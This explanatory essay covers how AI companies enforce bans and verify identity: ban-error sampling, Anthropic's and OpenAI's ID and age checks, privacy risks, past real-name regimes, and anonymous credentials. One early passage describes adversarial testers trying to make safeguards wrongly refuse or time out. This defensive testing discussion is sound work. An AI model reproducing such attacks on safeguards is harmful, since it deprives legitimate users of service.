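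The company can estimate how often it bans people by mistake without checking every ban. Reviewers could examine 1,000 bans chosen at random, including those that nobody appealed, in about 170 hours. If 3% were mistakes, the true share would very likely lie between 2% and 4%. They could draw separate samples for each reason for a ban, and for groups that say the company treats them unfairly. The public would learn far more from the published results than from the number of successful appeals. In a related request, the Oversight Board has asked platforms to report how many accounts they disable under each rule.

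The penalty should fall on whoever sent the forbidden request, as far as that person can be identified. A provider should warn an organisation and give it time to remove the person responsible before cutting off the whole organisation, unless the requests are dangerous enough that waiting could hurt somebody. An organisation that refuses to label its users for privacy reasons could earn the same treatment by responding to warnings quickly. The provider would have to judge whether the organisation was doing so, but it already makes that judgement before blocking one that does use labels.

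Honest defenders and biologists need another remedy, since their work will always look a little like an attack. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber lets approved people and organisations use models for security work. OpenAI checks their claims in advance, which a model can't do. However, the programme leaves out professionals who can't get approval, such as students, volunteers and people in small firms, and it may require users to prove who they are. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company is also introducing checks of government documents for some uses.

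Before releasing a safeguard, a company can test it on harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The harmless requests should come from the people the safeguard is most likely to misjudge. The network defenders' 2,390 requests are a good model because real people wrote them under pressure. But this test measures only accidental errors. The company also needs testers who deliberately try to make the safeguard refuse harmless requests or run out of time, and it should set a maximum acceptable success rate for them, as it would for testers who try to get harmful requests through.

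The same tests can show what a safeguard does when it fails. If a check times out, an agent could still read a file but have to wait for a person before deleting one or sending money. An attacker could still block the risky actions by delaying checks, so the user would lose some of the agent's help, but a delay would no longer stop all its work or let the worst actions through.

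## Does identity verification protect users or expose them?

A banned saboteur can open a new account with a new email address in two minutes. A company could stop him by asking every customer for a passport, but then it would have to keep the honest customers' passports safe too.

Identity verification requires users to prove their legal identity or age, usually with a government document and a live photograph. Anthropic and OpenAI ask only some of their users for it.

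### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic began its identity checks in April 2026. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, a side-by-side comparison of two versions of the company's help page, dates the first version to 13 April. Users asked to verify their identity must photograph an original passport, driving licence or identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic refuses scans, digital IDs, temporary paper documents and anything expired.

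Persona Identities, an identity-checking company, collects and holds the pictures. Anthropic sets the rules for how long Persona keeps them, but its help page doesn't give the number of days. Anthropic's staff can open the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, though Anthropic says it doesn't copy or store the pictures itself.

Anthropic's privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 lists the data in more detail. As quoted in PPC Land's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, the list includes the document and the information on it, a photo or video of the user's face, the result of the check, and "facial geometry templates", which are measurements that let software compare one picture of a face with another. The policy covers only personal accounts, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

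Anthropic has given different reasons for identity checks. In April, a spokesperson said they applied to a small number of cases of possible fraud or abuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). In June, another spokesperson, Thariq Shihipar, said they let users appeal instead of losing access if Anthropic had flagged but not banned them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. But the help page also mentions access to certain capabilities and "routine platform integrity checks", so a user may be asked for ID without having done anything suspicious.

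Someone who fails verification can try again, use another document, or contact Anthropic through a form. It is less clear what happens to someone who refuses. Tanya Chib, a technology lawyer quoted by PPC Land, objected that under EU law consent is valid only if refusing carries no penalty. If refusing means losing the account, as Shihipar implied, that is a penalty. Anthropic names legal grounds besides consent, but EU law protects biometric data more strictly than ordinary personal data.

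Anthropic has already changed its promises about this data. In June, it said on its help page that verification data stayed between the user, Persona and Anthropic. A later version of the page, which adds checks on businesses, replaces Persona with "our fraud prevention partners" and omits an earlier commitment that Persona would delete the data within set limits. Anthropic may have changed only the wording, but users can no longer tell from the page how many companies might handle their passports.

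Anthropic checks age separately, through a company called Yoti. If it sees signs that a Claude user is under 18, it disables the account until the user passes a check. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, users can submit a selfie from which software estimates their age, submit an identity document, or use Yoti's own app. Yoti deletes the pictures as soon as it has checked the user's age, and Anthropic learns only whether the user passed.

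### What OpenAI asks for

OpenAI's software first tries to guess a ChatGPT user's age from signals such as the topics they discuss, the times of day they are active and how old the account is. It moves likely minors to a version with less violent and sexual material. An adult can reverse this by sending Persona a selfie, an identity document or both. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes the pictures within seven days, and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age.

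A wrong age prediction does little harm because the account stays open. Verified users are also exempt from further predictions, so an adult can choose between showing her face once and letting software keep studying her habits. Users in Italy have less choice because the law there requires an age check. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, the company has deactivated the accounts of users who missed the deadline, though those users can recover them.

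OpenAI asks for proof of identity for some advanced models and features. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) reports that OpenAI blamed a "small minority of developers" who deliberately broke its rules when it introduced these checks in April 2025, and that one document could then verify a new organisation every 90 days. Now each person can verify only one account or organisation. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* adds that people who fail keep their existing access, but staff can't override the result or give details about it.

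The strictest individual checks are for Daybreak, the current form of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme for security professionals. Applicants show Persona a government document, and OpenAI also considers signals such as their device's health, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also log in with a physical security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful to anyone trying to frame them.

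However, verification can go wrong. OpenAI admits that a technical fault in its process led it to remove some approved individuals from Daybreak. It apologised but made them apply again, with no guarantee of getting back in, even though they had done everything it asked.

### Did Anthropic make it easier to tell the police?

According to *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), a short online summary, the July policy replaced Anthropic's requirement for a formal subpoena with a "good faith belief" standard, under which the company could share conversations without a court order.

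This misdescribes the old policy. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* had no subpoena requirement. Its clause on government authorities covered disclosures required by law, including responses to their requests and help with investigations. Anthropic could also disclose data to third parties if it decided this was necessary to protect anyone's health or safety. A passage for Canadian residents also used the words "in good faith".

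The subpoena requirement came from a separate page on government requests, where Anthropic promised to disclose user data to governments only in response to valid legal process, such as a subpoena or warrant, except in an emergency that might cause imminent physical harm or death. In its summary of the July changes, Anthropic mentioned "added clarity" about sharing data with third parties but did not mention withdrawing that promise. Clarifying a rule can give a company more freedom, so the wording is worth watching, but the reports are poor evidence that police gained a new way to get people's chats.

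### What can a verified name prevent?

Verification works best against one person with many accounts. If Ana's former manager opens twenty accounts and reports her video from each, a rule of one account per person reduces his twenty reports to one. Verification also makes a bad reputation harder to escape.

Identity verification does not stop real people from working together to abuse a reporting system, because they can show genuine documents. A Chinese internet office relied on nearly 100 real people when it had 286 posts removed in a week, and a network in Vietnam used many authentic accounts.

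Verification could also keep banned users from returning, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did when she opened a second OpenAI account. But checking only suspicious accounts would probably not have stopped her, because OpenAI hadn't noticed that the new account was hers. OpenAI would have had to check everybody to stop her reliably, so the strongest argument for verification supports the version that collects the most documents.

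The offer to flagged users is more modest and easier to defend. If Anthropic suspects that a program runs an account, or that the account's owner lives where Claude isn't available, an identity document and a live selfie may settle the question. They are much less useful when the company objects to what somebody typed, because Ana's passport can't show whether her question about malware was innocent or whether she was the one who asked it.

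### The drag performers on Facebook

In September 2014, Facebook locked hundreds of drag performers and other people out of their accounts for using names that weren't on their documents. Chris Cox, then the company's chief product officer, apologised on 1 October and said that one person had reported several hundred of the accounts as fake. Facebook had responded as usual by asking the owners to prove their names with identification, which could be as informal as a library card or a piece of mail.

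Facebook hadn't noticed the pattern because it received several hundred thousand reports of fake names every week. Cox wrote that 99% of them concerned people doing real harm, such as impersonators, bullies and scammers. If he was right, the other 1% still amounted to several thousand reports a week against people who weren't doing such harm.

A person could report the performers without convincing Facebook that they had hurt anyone, because the report only had to trigger a request for proof of identity. Performers who had kept their stage names separate from their jobs or families then had to reveal the connection to Facebook or lose their accounts. In December 2015, Facebook began testing changes that required people who reported a name to give more information and allowed account owners to explain special circumstances.

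An AI company that requires flagged users to show a passport could create the same opportunity for attackers, because anyone who can get an account flagged can force its owner to choose between revealing their identity and being banned. A saboteur who asks a small company's chatbot for malware might then get the owner's identity checked as well as the chatbot suspended. No such attack on an AI account is publicly known. An AI company can reduce the risk by having a person review the flag before it asks for documents.

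### South Korea's real-name law

In July 2007, South Korea began requiring its largest websites to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to post a comment. In 2009 the government extended the rule to all sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day. Sites commonly checked users' names against their resident registration numbers, which identify Koreans for life. People could still post under a nickname, but the website could find out who they were.

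The law's measured benefit was small. According to the Korea Communications Commission, malicious comments fell from 13.9% of comments on large portals in 2007 to 13.0% a year later. Even this fall might have had other causes, since the figures don't include similar sites that the law didn't cover. Daegon Cho, Soodong Kim and Alessandro Acquisti studied Korean comments in 2012 and found a significant overall drop in swearing and similar behaviour, though the effect differed between groups of users. The law may well have made some people more polite, but there is little sign that it transformed discussion.

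The risk became obvious in July 2011, when hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, a portal and a social network owned by SK Communications, in a country of about 50 million people. The stolen data included names, phone numbers, email addresses and encrypted resident registration numbers. Many Korean companies already collected registration numbers for their own purposes, but the law made it much harder for them to stop.

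On 23 August 2012, South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law. It found no clear evidence that illegal posts had decreased, and noted that users had moved to foreign websites. The law also kept people without a registration number, such as many foreigners, from commenting. YouTube had already avoided the rule in 2009 by switching off uploads and comments for accounts set to South Korea.

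The Korean evidence concerns rude comments, so it is an imperfect guide to AI misuse. Someone planning a cyberattack has more to fear from giving their real name than someone who insults an actor, and more reason to use a stolen ID.

### Discord's appeal files

Discord's identity checks were closer to what AI companies do now, because only some users had to submit documents. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that an intruder had broken into a customer-service system run by an outside company. It said about 70,000 users might have had photos of their government IDs exposed. The attackers claimed to have many more photos and demanded money, but Discord rejected their figures as part of an extortion attempt.

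The outside company had used the photographs to review appeals about age, so many of the people exposed had contacted Discord because they believed it had misjudged their age. An automated check can delete a picture within seconds, but a person reviewing an appeal needs the picture to stay available. Anthropic's staff can also open Persona's records to review appeals, so the files used in appeals most need a firm deletion date.

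How many identity documents a thief can steal from a company depends largely on how long the company keeps them. A service that checks 1,000 people a day would expose about 7,000 documents in a single break-in if it deleted them after a week, and 365,000 if it kept them for a year. Deleting a document after it has been stolen doesn't help, and people can't replace their faces as they would a password.

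In February 2026 Discord chose Persona for its age checks, then reversed the decision after users objected to the firm's ties to the investor Peter Thiel, according to The Next Web. Thiel's fund has also invested in Anthropic. The Next Web also reported that a security incident left about 2,500 of Persona's files accessible, though their contents are not fully known. The incident is a reason to ask Persona questions, but it is not evidence that the firm has leaked Claude users' passports.

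### When a name meets a conversation log

A passport scan stolen from Discord reveals who someone is. If an AI company links passports to accounts, a similar theft there could also reveal what users asked its chatbot about their marriages, debts or sleeping pills. These are often thoughts they have told nobody else, and they may have typed them because the chat seemed anonymous.

When identity verification links conversations to a legal name, someone reading a worrying conversation can find out who wrote it. The same link allows anyone who has a person's name to ask for every conversation that person has had. In a leak investigation, an employer's lawyers could demand any chats under Ana's legal name without first finding out which email address she used.

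Paying customers usually give a name with their card, so verification exposes them less than it exposes someone with a free account and an anonymous email address. But the name on a card is weak evidence of who is using an account, because anyone can pay with another person's card. A document and a live selfie are much stronger evidence, and they could mislead the police if an abusive husband later types threats on his wife's verified account. Persona would have confirmed her face on the day of the check, which doesn't show who used the laptop six months later.

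Keeping identity documents at an outside company means a hacker would have to break into two systems to get both a user's passport and their chats. It protects less against a court, which can order each company to hand over what it holds. Anthropic promises not to share identity data with outsiders except in response to valid legal process, which, as the ICE subpoenas showed, may not require a judge.

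Even a little information can identify someone when it is combined with a chat log. OpenAI may receive a date of birth from Persona. In a town of 30,000 people whose ages span 80 years, each date of birth belongs to about one person on average. If Ana has mentioned her town in a chat, the two facts could be enough to find her. OpenAI only needs to know whether she is over 18, so it would be safer for Persona to pass on a yes or no, as Yoti does for Anthropic.

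### People with the wrong document, or none

The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have documents that AI companies won't accept. An asylum seeker may have only a temporary paper document, and a woman who has fled a violent partner may have left her passport in his house. Neither can verify their identity under Anthropic's published rules, though both could prove their age with a Yoti selfie.

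A government can also take away a citizen's means of verification. In September 2023 Belarus stopped renewing passports at its embassies, so exiles had to either let their passports expire or return to a country where they might be arrested. OpenAI and Anthropic refuse expired documents. OpenAI accepts residence permits, so one from another country might help, but not every exile has one.

In October 2026, several Russians living abroad said that Anthropic banned them immediately after they uploaded their Russian passports, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). One lived in New Zealand on a four-year visa and had paid for his subscription two days earlier. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia.

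Anthropic's rules exclude people who are physically in an unsupported country such as Russia, companies registered there, and those companies' employees anywhere in the world, as Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains. Russian citizenship alone doesn't exclude anyone. A Russian in New Zealand who worked remotely for a Moscow company would therefore break the rules by using Claude, but a Russian there with a local job would not.

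It isn't clear what caused the bans. Anthropic may have treated a Russian passport as a sign that the user was in Russia. It may also have checked these people because it already suspected them of something else. A user in Georgia published a message from Anthropic that cited "a large number of signals" of violations but didn't name any. Some people with Chinese passports passed, although China is also unsupported. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone caused the bans.

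Before uploading a passport, a critic of the Russian government who has fled to Georgia has to consider that Anthropic may close the account, and that a record may connect their legal name with questions about protests, visas and relatives still in Russia. The Russian government can't easily subpoena an American company, but a criminal with a stolen police email account could send a forged emergency request for that record on the government's behalf.

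### Proving one fact without giving a name

A bouncer who looks at a driving licence to check someone's age also sees a name and address. An anonymous credential is a digital document that avoids this, because its holder can prove one fact from it and hide everything else. David Chaum proposed the basic idea in the 1980s, and cryptographers have since made it much more practical. For an age check it could work like this:

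1. Ana shows her documents once to an issuer, such as a passport office. Her phone creates a secret number and sends the issuer a disguised version of it.
2. The issuer signs a credential that ties her date of birth to the disguised secret. Anyone can check the signature, but only the issuer can produce it. The credential stays on her phone.
3. A chatbot company asks whether she is over 18 and sends a random number, so that nobody can pass the check by replaying an old answer.
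4. Her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is that she holds a credential from this issuer, that its date of birth is at least 18 years ago, and that she knows the secret inside it.
5. The company checks the proof. It never sees her name, her date of birth or the issuer's signature. Each proof looks different, so the company and the issuer can't trace it to her visit even if they compare their records.

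Anonymous credentials are practical on an ordinary phone, and in 2025 Google published software for proving age with them. Yoti's app gives Anthropic a similarly narrow answer, but a user who chooses the document check has to trust Yoti to delete the picture. An anonymous credential leaves the chatbot company and its contractor with no picture to delete.

An age proof doesn't stop a banned user from coming back, since the same adult can prove her age a thousand times. For that, the company needs to recognise a returning person without learning who it is. It can turn its own name into a public number h, and have each phone use its secret s to compute a code:

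N = hˢ mod p

"Mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p, a large public prime number. In a small example where p is 23, h is 2 and Ana's secret is 7, 2⁷ is 128, so her code is 13. She gets the same code every time she signs up with that company, so it can ban code 13. At another company, where h is 3, her code would be 2. With the enormous numbers that real systems use, no publicly known practical method can work out the secret from a code or link one person's codes at different companies, though a large quantum computer could make this possible.

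Ana must also prove that code 13 is hers without revealing the 7. Her phone picks a random number, say 5, and sends 2⁵ mod 23, which is 9. The company replies with a random challenge, say 3. The phone answers with 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, which it can shorten to 4, because the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps. The company then checks that

2⁴ mod 23 = 9 × 13³ mod 23

Both sides equal 16, so it accepts. The random 5 hides Ana's secret, and an impostor without the secret could prepare a correct answer only by guessing the challenge in advance. A complete system would also prove that the 7 is the number the issuer signed, so that she can't invent a new secret after a ban.

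### One credential for each person

In 2024, researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, MIT and other institutions proposed using such methods to tell people from AI systems online. Their paper, *Personhood credentials*, sets two main requirements. An issuer should give each person at most one credential, and nobody should be able to connect that person's activity across services, even if the services and the issuer cooperate.

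Such a credential could stop most of the repeat accounts that worry AI companies without revealing users' names. It would let a service count reports from distinct people, and it could show that a flagged account belongs to a human being. But the issuer could refuse a credential to a dissident or cancel one she already had. A government that issued credentials could also give itself 10,000 extra ones and file 10,000 false reports that appeared to come from different citizens.

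Several competing issuers would let people turn to another if one failed them, but a service that accepted credentials from five issuers would have to let some people open five accounts. That tradeoff may be worthwhile, because five accounts are much less useful to an attacker than 5,000, and they would let a performer keep a stage name separate from a legal one.

People who steal or buy credentials are harder to keep out. Someone could sell their own credential, or an abusive husband could use the one on his wife's phone. CoinDesk reported in 2023 that people in China were buying accounts on Worldcoin, a project that scans irises to issue proofs of personhood, that had been verified with scans of people in other countries. A credential locked to a phone by fingerprint would be harder to steal, but a poor person could still be paid to hand over the phone and unlock it. Large-scale abuse would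 become expensive, though, because each credential gives its buyer only one code per service, so an abuser would need many of them.

However, a wrongful ban would do more harm. Today, someone whom a classifier misjudges can often limit the damage by opening another account, though this breaks the rules. If each person had one credential for life, a wrongly banned user would lose the service for good unless somebody corrected the mistake. The same is true of OpenAI's rule that a person can verify only one account. A company that makes its bans inescapable should also let them expire, unless the violation was very serious.

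Anonymous credentials keep a company from learning a user's verified name, but other information may still identify the user. Ana may name her town or her employer in a chat, and her internet address and payment card may identify her as well. Having a verified name also sometimes saves lives, since without one, a company that sees a credible threat might be unable to tell the police who the user is. Some designs let a court reveal the hidden name, but this would restore much of the danger for people whose governments control the courts.

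Someone with no documents may also be unable to get a credential, because the issuer must first establish who she is. Issuers could accept a sworn statement from a doctor, a shelter or a refugee agency, at the risk of more fraud. AI companies could let people without documents use ordinary features and require stronger proof only for tools that could do serious harm. OpenAI largely does this with its restricted models, where people who fail a check keep the access they already had.
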